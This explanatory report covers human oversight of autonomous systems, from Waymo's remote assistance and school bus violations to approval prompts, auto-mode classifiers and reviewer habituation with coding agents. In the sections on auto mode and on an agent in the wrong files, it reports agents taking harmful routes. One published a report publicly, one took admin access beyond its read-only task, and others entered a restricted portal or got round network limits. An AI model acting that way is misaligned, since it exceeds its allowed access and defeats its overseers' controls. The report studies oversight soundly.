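A 16 percent chance of illegally driving past children is far too high when the alternative is to wait perhaps another minute. The car should stay stopped and ask someone else. A second "No" would reduce that chance to about 0.4 percent if the two agents' mistakes were independent. They might not be, because both agents could be looking at the same poor picture. These figures are invented, and Waymo has not said how its software combines an agent's answer with its own estimate.

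#### What investigators have found since

The Austin case was one of many. The city's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars because of an earlier fault. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software change had caused cars waiting for a school bus to classify themselves as blocking it, so they moved off to let it pass. Waymo had finished installing the correction on 17 November.

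The January case therefore happened after the correction, and the known events include a person's wrong answer that the recall report does not mention. Correcting the car's own decision-making could not prevent an agent from giving it false information. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA said it was investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the correction (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026). Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

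The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months and noted that the NTSB's recommendations are not binding. He also criticised Waymo for continuing to operate during school bus hours after the school district had asked it to stop. That criticism holds whatever caused the wrong answer, and even though Waymo's overall crash record compares well with that of human drivers.

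### New rules for remote assistance

California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists training and licensing standards for remote staff. Companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official request. The department can also limit the size of a company's fleet. The emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

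These rules respond to the blackout, when a dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. They do less about requests for help from cars. The 30-second limit applies to emergency workers, so a car's request can still wait longer. The rules also require remote assistants to hold a driver's licence, but the department told the California State Assembly that a foreign one is acceptable. A licence would probably not have prevented the mistake in Austin.

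Companies must now report "immobilizations", in which a car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on after receiving advice does not count. The reports will therefore show how often remote assistance fails badly, but not how often cars ask for help, how long they wait or how often the answers are wrong. Anyone applying the asking rule to a real fleet would need those three missing figures.

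Markey asked NHTSA to investigate how companies use remote assistance and said he was working on a federal bill to regulate it.

### What a good question shows

The NTSB's preliminary account does not describe what the agent in Michigan saw, so it is still unclear whether a better question would have produced a better answer. But the question's wording had weaknesses that a designer could correct.

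"Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions. An agent might answer "No" because the vehicle does not look like a school bus or because its lights seem to be off, and the answer does not show which. Asking "Are the red lights flashing?" and "Is a stop arm out?" would separate what the agent can see from the legal conclusion, which the car can draw by itself. A choice between "Yes" and "No" also gives an agent who cannot see well enough no way to report that. KnowNo's extra option for anything not on its list serves a similar purpose.

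The agent also needs to know what depends on the answer. A more complete request might include the following:

| What the agent needs to know | What the car could show |
|---|---|
| What the car has detected | Live video of the bus, with a replay of the last ten seconds |
| What the car is unsure about | A box around the lights and the stop arm |
| What each answer will cause | "If no, the car will pass the bus" |
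| How much time there is | "The car can wait here" |
| What happens without an answer | "The car will stay stopped until the bus moves" |

The replay helps the agent because flashing lights can be dark in any single frame. Stating the consequences of each answer helps because "No" may feel like the cautious answer, although here it let the car move. Telling the agent that the car can wait removes a reason to hurry.

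It is harder to decide whether the car should show its own guess. An agent who sees "90 percent likely to be active" may look more carefully before disagreeing, but may also approve the guess without looking, as people often do with a machine that is usually right. One solution is to hide the guess until the agent answers. If the two conflict and a mistake could injure someone, the car could show the disputed part of the picture and ask the agent to look again, or send the question to a second agent.

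If a fuller question takes 45 seconds to answer instead of 30, the 70 agents in the earlier example can clear only 93 requests a minute instead of 140. A company can still give its agents the extra time for questions about school buses if its cars stop sending requests whose answers rarely change what the cars do.

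## Guiding software agents through approvals, plans and interruptions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code read files, write code and run it. Like a robotaxi, an agent may need an answer from a person, but the differences between its work and driving affect how a person can help.

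A car mostly steers, accelerates and brakes, while a software agent might search the web, rename a file and buy a train ticket within a minute. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user instruction set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

An agent can usually stop without danger, so in Zilberstein's terms it has many idle actions. People can also reverse much of what it does, for example by restoring an earlier version of a file. But nobody can make a published password secret again, and the same kind of action can be harmless or harmful depending on its target. Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but uploading it to a public website may reveal a company's secrets. The person supervising an agent therefore has more time to think than a driver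 does, but has to pick out the few actions that need careful review.

### Where a person can step in

A person can guide an agent at six points, and needs different feedback at each:

| Point | What the person provides | What the agent must show |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | A goal and its limits | How it interprets the request and what it is assuming |
| Answering a question | A missing fact or preference | Where it is stuck and what each answer would lead it to do |
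| Editing the plan | Corrections to the steps | The steps, in words the person can understand and change |
| Approving an action | Permission or refusal | The exact action, what it affects and whether anyone can undo it |
| Interrupting | A stop, a correction or a takeover | The current step, recent actions and what comes next |
| Checking the result | Acceptance or a request for more work | The result, how the agent reached it and what is missing |

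*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that supports all six. A lead program called the Orchestrator assigns work to agents that browse the web, write code and handle files, and it can also assign steps to the user as a member of the team.

#### Agreeing on a plan

Suppose an employee asks Magentic-UI to book a shuttle to work. If the request is unclear, its Orchestrator asks a question. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language, which the employee can edit directly or change by sending a message, for example to correct the booking link and pick-up point. The system doesn't start carrying out the plan until the employee accepts it.

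Correcting an agent's plan takes seconds and may avoid hours of repeated work. The user may also know things the agent does not. If an agent told to buy a charger for a Surface laptop plans to search Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft's website officially sells it can change that step.

The designers chose ordinary language for plans because most users could not check a computer program, although a program could express more complicated plans. But short plans leave a lot out, and on three of the four sets of test tasks, the median plan had only two steps. A user could accept a good plan such as "Find the papers, then put them in a spreadsheet" without knowing which websites the agent will visit or which files it will overwrite.

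Twelve people tried the system for an hour each, running three tasks at once. They often edited plans to add their own preferences, but some complained that the agent did not follow their changes. An editable plan is useful only if edits change what the agent does, and the display should confirm that the agent's actions have changed. The pilots Sarter and Woods tested missed the same distinction between a system receiving a command and acting on it.

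#### Questions and interruptions

The Orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense. It is instructed to ask the user for help only when it needs clarification or the other agents have failed. Mozannar and colleagues settled on this wording through informal trials because they had no data on the right moment to interrupt someone. They lacked the estimates needed to apply the previous section's rule for when to ask.

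Working alone, Magentic-UI correctly answered 30.3 percent of 162 questions that required web searches, files or calculations. With help from a simulated user, it answered 51.9 percent correctly, although it asked for help in only 10 percent of tasks. The simulated user was a language model that had notes on how a person had solved each problem.

The result overstates the benefit of asking a few questions, because the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18 percent of tasks, when the agent had none. Mozannar and colleagues call their estimate of the value of human help a lower bound, since real people can step in at any time. But real people can also be busy or wrong, and few would have the simulated user's notes on the solution.

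The user can also interrupt the agent. The employee booking a shuttle can pause it, choose a different seat in the same browser and let it continue. The interface shows that the user is in control and prompts them to tell the agent what they changed. If the employee doesn't, the agent might continue as if the old seat were still selected.

To interrupt an agent well, users need to know what it has done so far. Several participants wanted to leave the agent running in the background, but when they came back, some found it hard to work out what it had done. Two suggested a summary of the current state of each task. Four wanted to change a step the agent had already completed and rerun the work from there, because they had noticed the mistake too late to interrupt the agent.

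#### Approvals and final checks

Before each action, a part of Magentic-UI called the action guard decides whether the user must approve it. The developer has labelled every type of action in advance:

- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file. The user must approve it.
- Never irreversible, such as scrolling down a page. The agent goes ahead.
- Maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button. A language model looks at the particular case and decides whether to ask.

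Half of the participants thought they should not have to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but participants did want to approve payments and emails. Four asked for a third choice besides approving and refusing. Bhatt and Mayer (2026), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction*, likewise argue that people should be able to modify a suggestion as well as accept or reject it. They have not tested their framework, and they consider it unsuitable for frequent, less critical interactions. That limits its use for most of what an agent does, but an option to modify would suit a payment for the wrong amount.

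When the task is finished, the user can read the answer, review the actions and screenshots, or ask further questions. Some participants checked everything, and others only glanced at the result. One noticed that the agent had not taken aquarium prices from the official website but decided to trust it anyway. The agent's record revealed this weakness, but the user still had to decide whether it was worth correcting. An agent could make that decision easier by putting "prices not from the official site" beside the total instead of leaving the source in a list of actions.

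### The role of the user

Systems differ in how many of these six points they offer. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role left to the user:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request | Directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan or the output, and can take over at any time |
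| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Gives feedback or pauses the agent, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it is blocked or needs permission | Approves, refuses or supplies something such as a password |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything | Reads a log and can shut the agent down |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, while a simple program that runs calculations unsupervised has a lot. Bradshaw and colleagues drew the same distinction, between self-sufficiency and self-directedness, for the Mars rovers.

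The scheme improves on Sheridan and Verplank's levels because it specifies which controls the user has. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses it to sort companies' agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. But critics of the older scale objected that one number cannot describe a job with many parts, and the scheme has the same weakness. In Magentic-UI, for example, the user is a collaborator when editing the plan, an approver when the action guard requests approval for a payment, and an observer while the agent scrolls.

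A higher level is not always riskier either. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money by itself with one that needs a simple approval first. The risks are similar if the user approves without thinking. They list preventing such "rubber stamping" as an open problem for agents at level 4.

### What approval costs

Approving every action sounds like the safest arrangement, but the time adds up. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to finish a task, and the user spends 10 seconds on each:

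200 × 10 seconds = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes

If only 10 of the actions are irreversible, the user could instead spend a full minute on each of those and let the agent take the other 190 without asking:

10 × 60 seconds = 600 seconds, or 10 minutes

The selective user spends less than a third of the time but gives each important action six times as much attention, and can do other work between requests. Claude Code originally asked permission for every file change and command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that this stopped people from starting a large task and walking away.

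The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly. If the software classifies one of the 10 irreversible actions as harmless, the user never sees it. A user asked to approve every action would have had 10 seconds to notice it, though among 190 harmless requests.

Those 10 seconds may be worth very little. If one action in 200 is dangerous, approval prompts work like an alarm with a positive predictive value of 0.5 percent, far below the level at which people start to ignore alarms.

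### Approval by habit

A person who has approved many harmless requests may start approving new ones without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. That figure alone does not prove that they had stopped reading, because most of the commands were probably safe. Finding out requires measuring how users respond to dangerous commands.

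Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent).

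The automatic check blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers refused, as well as 800 that they approved. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the check missed, or about 5 percent, which is lower than their overall rate. Six cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that a person clicking through prompts adds little to a good automatic check.

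Anthropic sells Claude Code and used this study to justify changing the product. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, but they were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. The 89 percent figure should also be read alongside the rate of needless blocks, because a check that blocked everything would score 100 percent. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10 percent of sessions included a blocked action, but that figure does not show how many of the blocks were right.

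#### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Evidence from outside the company comes from open-source projects, where volunteers and employees review proposed code changes, known as pull requests, before adding them to the software. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months:

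| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell from 37.8 percent in January 2025 to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

The rise could still be justified, because the agents received updates during those months and their code may have improved. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of this. They found that approval depended more on how many reviews a person had done than on the date, which suggests that better agents don't fully explain the rise. But people gained experience as time passed, so the two effects are hard to separate.

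Yu and colleagues think habit fits the data better than justified trust, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. But comments would also fall if the code improved and everyone read it just as carefully, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write. The planted commands in Anthropic's study are better evidence of inattention because the right answer was known.

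A company could plant faults in its own reviews in the same way, as long as it made sure none reached users. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers, examining long runs of approvals by one person, and showing reviewers their approval rates alongside the defects found later. The last of these would give reviewers the outcome feedback that Berger and colleagues found missing from most experiments.

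Reviewers' language may also show early signs of habituation. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) trained a classifier to detect it from changes in the style of review comments. The classifier scored 0.74 on a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for a version that used standard language features. At that accuracy, it could help a manager decide whose reviews to sample, but it would wrongly flag too many people for its results to serve as proof of carelessness.

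#### Why people reject plans more often

Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans they saw but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more mistakes, but there are also good reasons to expect users to read them more carefully. A plan appears once, when the user is already thinking about the task. It also concerns what the user wants. The participants who steered Belsare's robot arm could easily correct its estimate of their goal for the same reason. Judging a request to run an unfamiliar command requires technical knowledge that the user may not have, and refusing the request delays the work.

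Designers can therefore make better use of a person's attention by having an agent ask about its plans and a few serious actions instead of everything it does. The agent still needs approval for those actions after a person approves its plan, because it may meet an obstacle the plan did not cover and choose a harmful way around it.

### From approving to interrupting

As users gain experience, they tend to move from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience,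 from about 5 percent of work steps to about 9 percent.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, or in this report's terms, a move from in the loop to on the loop. Someone who approves each action has little need to interrupt, because refusing the next request also stops the agent. But people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to trust agents from the start, so experience alone may not have caused the change.

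Interruption works for slow mistakes, but not for a command that deletes a database in less than a second. A user who sees an agent spending ten minutes on the wrong part of a program can redirect it and lose only ten minutes of work. Even then, the user has to be watching, and people are poor at watching for rare events. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that in the longest sessions, agents worked for more than 40 minutes at a time, longer than the half-hour limit Bainbridge drew from vigilance research.

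Many users also switch off the prompts that would protect them. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off altogether.

#### Replacing prompts with an automatic check

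In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A separate classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

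Anthropic describes three actions that the check stopped within the company. After an upload to an internal drive failed, one agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing records, chose a role with full administrative control. The third action would have stopped hundreds of processors that were training AI models. Each agent had a legitimate task but chose a harmful way to do it, so a user who checked only the goal would have found nothing wrong.

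The company also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the kinds of work they gave the agent may have differed between the two. The rates across all sessions are probably much lower, since these percentages cover only flagged ones.

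Auto mode creates a mode problem like those Sarter and Woods studied in aircraft. It suspends a user's broadest permission rules, which apply again as soon as the user leaves it. Someone who switches to manual approval for more control over a delicate job may therefore reactivate an old rule that lets commands run without any check. The interface should list any such rules when the user switches.

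Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to systems in use. People then make fewer decisions, but these are harder and come after long stretches in which the software handled everything.

### How much guidance agents still need

Users of coding agents have delegated far more of the execution than the planning. In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

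Greater knowledge of the subject was associated with better results. Sessions with users rated as novices at the task ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or above. In sessions where something went wrong, novices gave up with no code written 19 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

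Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, so closer supervision of each action does not explain what the experts achieved. Someone who can state exactly which accounting rules a program must enforce gives the agent enough guidance to work longer between instructions, and can recognise a wrong result at the end.

These findings have a weakness because Claude rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude rather than Claude correcting the user. A session that went well for other reasons might have made its user look more expert.

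#### Why long tasks need checks along the way

Agents can complete some tasks that would take a person hours, but not reliably. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures this with a time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it has a 50 percent chance of completing. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reprinted by The Greek Courier, explains that task length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model runs. METR also calculates an 80 percent horizon, which is shorter because it requires greater reliability.

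A simple model illustrates the gap. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at any point in a task, and its 50 percent horizon is *H*. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then:

*S* = 0.5^(*t*/*H*)

If *H* is 10 hours, the agent has an 80 percent chance of completing a task of about 3.2 hours and a 99 percent chance of completing one of about 9 minutes. An agent that completes a ten-hour task half the time can therefore still need frequent checks from a user who cannot tolerate failure. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates for any actual model, because real agents do not fail at a constant rate and can correct some of their own mistakes.

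Checks help most when they catch a mistake before more work depends on it. If a person can verify the result after each hour of a ten-hour task, a failure wastes about an hour of work instead of the whole job. The agent should therefore divide its work into parts that someone can test separately, and report which tests passed.

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" that would directly measure how much guidance an agent needs. The evaluator first runs the agent alone. If too many tasks fail, the evaluator allows approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the required success rate. This identifies the least human involvement the agent needs for those tasks, which would be more useful to an employer than its unassisted score.

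### When people cannot review everything

Agents can produce work faster than people can check it. A team that has 40 hours a week for code review and spends an hour on each change can review 40 changes. If agents raise the number of new changes to 50 a week, the team must either let 10 unreviewed changes pile up each week or cut each review to 48 minutes. At 160 changes a week, reviewing them all would leave only 15 minutes for each.

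Yu and colleagues found signs of such pressure. The median time from a pull request's submission to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. The researchers think the requests probably spent most of that time waiting in a queue, since reviewers were also writing fewer comments. A manager who saw only the longer review times might wrongly conclude that people were reviewing more carefully.

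Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans submitted about 25 percent more pull requests. The comparison does not show that auto mode caused the increase, and more pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful software. If the number of reviewers stays the same, faster agents may only lengthen the queue of pull requests waiting for review.

Mozannar and colleagues see running many agents at once as one of the main benefits of the technology, but say it is limited by people's ability to oversee them. The fan-out formula applies here too, but interaction time should include the time people need to check an agent's work, even when the agent never asks a question. A stalled robotaxi obviously needs help, whereas an agent that has finished its work badly can look the same as one that has finished it well.

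### An agent in the wrong files

Supervision can also fail because the person learns too late what the agent did. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information about public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal and opened both public and private files. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, the Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data.

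OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, while reviewing its models' activity. It informed the Australian government, the portal's owner, 30 days later, on 10 September. The action was long over by the time OpenAI discovered it, so nobody could interrupt the agent or refuse it permission.

Faster detection did not solve the problem in another case. On 20 September, an agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post and reached an outside chatbot despite restrictions on its network access. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes, and a person began examining it three minutes later. But the company's procedures did not ensure a prompt stop, and the run continued until about two and a half hours had passed.

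OpenAI also found that it had misread some alerts. When an agent failed to obtain the information it was looking for, reviewers sometimes concluded that it had not contacted an external service, when it already had. An alert should report the two separately, for example "Contacted an external service: yes" and "Obtained the information: no". It should also state whether the agent is still running and who has the authority to stop it.

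OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should prevent the kind of access that occurred in September. A block works even when nobody is watching, but the supervisor still needs to know when an agent runs into one, because the agent may then try a route that nobody has thought to block.

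## What changes when machines decide more like people

A software agent that writes its plan in ordinary sentences and answers questions about it can seem more like a human assistant than an autopilot does. People might therefore expect to supervise it as they would a colleague. Whether they can do so depends on what "like people" means, because the phrase covers four properties that do not always occur together.

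### Four kinds of likeness

Each machine in this table resembles a person in one way only:

| Likeness | Example | What its user needs from the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Equal competence | A route planner finds routes as good as a taxi driver's by comparing millions of combinations of roads | Its limits and assumptions, because nobody can follow the calculation |
| Similar method | A ship's computer applies the collision rules in the order a navigator would, but often fails to detect small boats | The rule it is applying and the vessels it has detected |
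| Similar errors | A car's camera system misses pedestrians in dark clothing at night, as drivers do | A different kind of check, such as a heat-sensing camera |
| Humanlike manner | A car has a name and a voice but drives no better than before | Plain statements of what it cannot do |

A human supervisor is less useful when the machine makes similar errors to the human, although such errors may sound reassuring because people can understand them. Suppose a driver and a car each miss 10 percent of hazards. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1 percent of hazards. If they always miss the same hazards, both miss 10 percent, and the driver adds no protection.

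Another problem arises when a machine performs as well as a person but uses a different method. People often predict what a colleague will do by imagining what they would do themselves. Klein, Woods and colleagues warn in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004) that this does not usually work with machines. A passenger who has watched a car handle heavy traffic well may assume that it can also handle an empty street with a fallen power line, because a person who could handle the traffic could probably handle the power line too. If the car drives by a different method, its performance in traffic is weak evidence that it can handle the power line.

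### Norman's case against middling intelligence

Norman argued in 1989 that automation was causing trouble because its intelligence was at an intermediate level. It did work that people used to do, so they lost touch with the details, but they sometimes had to take over because it could not handle every abnormal situation. It was also not intelligent enough to keep them informed, so they took over unprepared. He wanted designers to make automation either less intelligent or more intelligent.

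The fuel leak shows why an autopilot of intermediate intelligence could be worse than a simpler or more intelligent one. A very simple autopilot that held the control wheel in one position would let the aircraft start to roll as fuel drained from one wing, and the crew would notice. A much more intelligent autopilot would keep the aircraft level and alert the crew that it was correcting more than usual. The real autopilot kept the aircraft level without alerting them. Norman concluded that such machines were not powerful enough, disagreeing with people who complained of "overautomation" and thought them too powerful.

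His argument combines two abilities that designers can build separately. A gauge can show how hard an autopilot is working, and a simple program can check for a known fault such as this leak, but detecting unforeseen faults requires intelligence. His argument is therefore strongest for machines that work in varied surroundings, where designers cannot list in advance everything worth reporting.

A more intelligent machine may also remain in the dangerous middle. If it reports 99 of every 100 abnormalities, its crew has little reason to look for the one it misses. This is Endsley's automation conundrum applied to warnings. The meta-analysis of 18 experiments on degrees of automation does not settle this, because it ranked machines by how much of the work they did, not by whether they could recognise and report trouble.

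#### What language models add

Norman wrote that a machine would need to know the aircraft's systems and reason about what each control setting implied in order to notice any fuel problem, including one its designers had not foreseen. It would then have to raise the problem as a crew member would.

Language models now meet part of this description. Given the fuel settings and gauge readings as text, a model can often point out that a tank should not be emptying, even if no programmer has written a rule for that fault. It can also answer follow-up questions in ordinary language.

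Machines are less dependable at monitoring themselves, which Norman called a "higher-level of awareness". A language model connected to an autopilot cannot report that the wheel is turning unless engineers give it the wheel's position. A model's confidence is also an unreliable sign of whether it is likely to be wrong, so Ren and colleagues had to calibrate their robot's confidence against 400 examples. The model must also determine when a change is worth mentioning, and Mozannar and colleagues had no data to guide that choice for their agents.

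A machine that converses fluently can still have a version of the problem Norman described, in which automation is capable enough to take over a task but not to give adequate feedback. If it discusses the weather and the route, the crew may assume that it would also mention a fuel leak, which they would have no reason to expect from a silent autopilot.

### When both parties were human

The Cape Cod crash suggests that more humanlike intelligence would not be enough to solve the problem of poor feedback. Feedback failed there between two humans, when a first officer did not realise that his silent captain was incapacitated.

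According to the NTSB report that Norman quotes, the first officer testified that he had made all but one of the required callouts. The investigators accepted that the captain's silence alone would probably not have alerted the first officer, because this captain rarely answered. They thought the steep approach, rapid descent and high speed should have. But the captain often flew low, and Norman saw obvious social pressure on the first officer not to challenge him.

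Intelligence was therefore not enough to produce good feedback. The airline's rules required pilots to answer callouts, and if the captain had always done so, his silence would have been a sign of a problem.

A captain's silence is stronger evidence of incapacity when healthy captains rarely miss calls. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the flight there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a captain will be incapacitated during the approach, and that an incapacitated captain never answers. The first officer calls three times and hears nothing. If a healthy captain misses 2 percent of calls, each independently, three silences are 125,000 times as likely from an incapacitated captain as from a healthy one, and the chance of incapacity rises to about 93 percent. If a healthy captain ignores 90 percent of calls, the same three silences raise it only to about 1 in 7,300.

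If an agent sends no messages while all is well, its user cannot tell from its silence whether it is working or has crashed. Klein and colleagues say that anyone who drops out of joint work must signal this to the others, but an incapacitated captain or a crashed program cannot do so. It is safer for the machine to confirm at regular intervals that it is working, so that a missing confirmation alerts the user to a possible failure.

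Whoever notices a problem must also act on it. In the United Airlines simulator study, first officers were reluctant to take control, and the slowest response took four minutes. An aircraft 1,000 feet up and descending at 700 feet a minute reaches the ground in about 86 seconds. A machine can be built to take control without hesitating to contradict the captain, but its designers have to decide in advance when it may take over from a person.

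### How the interface may change

If machines get better at reasoning about unfamiliar situations and discussing them, the interface will probably change in four ways:

| Change | Conventional machine | More humanlike machine | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| From readings to intentions and reasons | "Wheel 15° left" | "Steering left because the right engine has lost power" | The stated reason may be wrong |
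| From commands to goals | "Descend to 5,000 feet" | "Land before the storm arrives" | The machine may interpret the goal differently |
| From fixed displays to conversation | A gauge that is always in the same place | A spoken remark and a chance to ask about it | Speech interrupts, and the user may miss it |
| From one model to two | The user learns how the machine behaves | The machine also learns how the user behaves | Each may change while the other is adapting to it |

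These changes mostly add to the old interface rather than replace it. A pilot who hears that the right engine has lost power still needs the engine instruments to check the claim, and the wheel position to prepare to take over.

A goal leaves more to the machine than a command does, so it has to come with limits. "Land before the storm arrives" does not rule out a runway that is too short. Klein and colleagues recommend policies, which are explicit bounds on a machine's behaviour that people can change while it is working. They also want machines to be able to negotiate goals when circumstances change. If the storm speeds up, the machine should be able to propose another airport, and the crew to refuse it. Planning software that accepts a fixed set of goals and returns a complete plan does not allow such negotiation.

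To take part in such a discussion, the machine needs some idea of what its user knows. At an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display, and the brigade commander telephoned a staff member to make sure he had seen it. The display could not show whether anyone had noticed the event. A machine that tracked its user's attention could make that check, though Klein and colleagues thought in 2004 that few machines could interpret signs of attention with real understanding.

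A machine that adapts to its user becomes harder to predict. Suppose a coding agent learns that its user always approves changes to test files and stops asking about them. The user may still expect to be asked. This resembles a pilot's surprise when an aircraft changes mode by itself, except that no manual lists the agent's modes. The agent should therefore tell the user what it has learned and let the user reverse it.

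#### Deciding when to speak

Conversation also requires good timing. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested the timing of spoken messages with 41 passengers in a virtual-reality simulation of a self-driving car. The passengers watched the road, did a counting task with regular breaks on a phone, or watched videos on the phone.

With one policy, the car announced every event as soon as it happened. With the other, it used the event's importance and what the passenger was doing to decide whether to speak at once, wait 20 seconds or stay silent. Participants found the selective policy more appropriate and much less interruptive. Their trust in the car's decisions about when to speak did not differ between the policies.

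The researchers had recorded the messages and chosen their timing in advance. The experiment shows that people value good timing, but not that a language model could achieve it. Participants also did none of the driving, so the results do not show whether a driver who heard fewer messages would still be ready to take over.

*Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) describes a trial better suited to that question. A language model made conversation with people in a real automated car on a closed route, which was meant to counter the fatigue that comes from having little to do. The drive lasted about 55 minutes and included several takeover requests, the last of them for a sudden lane change. A design like this can measure what drivers do when asked to take over, as well as how they feel about being spoken to.

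### Movement that reveals a goal

A robot can also communicate an intention without words. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion, which matches what people expect when they already know the goal, from legible motion, which lets people who do not know the goal work it out quickly. Their models, which assume that observers expect efficient movement, predicted that the two qualities can conflict, and their experiments confirmed this.

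A simplified calculation shows how. A robot's hand starts 100 centimetres from a shelf with two bottles on it, each 10 centimetres to one side of the centre line. The robot wants the bottle on the right. Halfway there, an observer compares how far the hand still is from each bottle. If *d*ₗ and *d*ᵣ are the distances left to go to the left and right bottles, and *β* measures how strongly the observer expects efficient movement, the odds in favour of the right bottle are:

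odds = e^(*β*(*d*ₗ − *d*ᵣ))

With *β* at 0.5 per centimetre and no initial preference between the bottles, the results are:

| Position of the hand halfway to the shelf | Difference in remaining distance | Observer's confidence in the right bottle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm to the right (the straight path) | 2.0 cm | 73% |
| 15 cm to the right | 5.7 cm | 94% |
| 40 cm to the right | 12.4 cm | 99.8% |

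Swinging 15 centimetres out lengthens the whole path by only about 2 centimetres but makes the goal much clearer. Someone who already knew the goal would find the straight path more natural.

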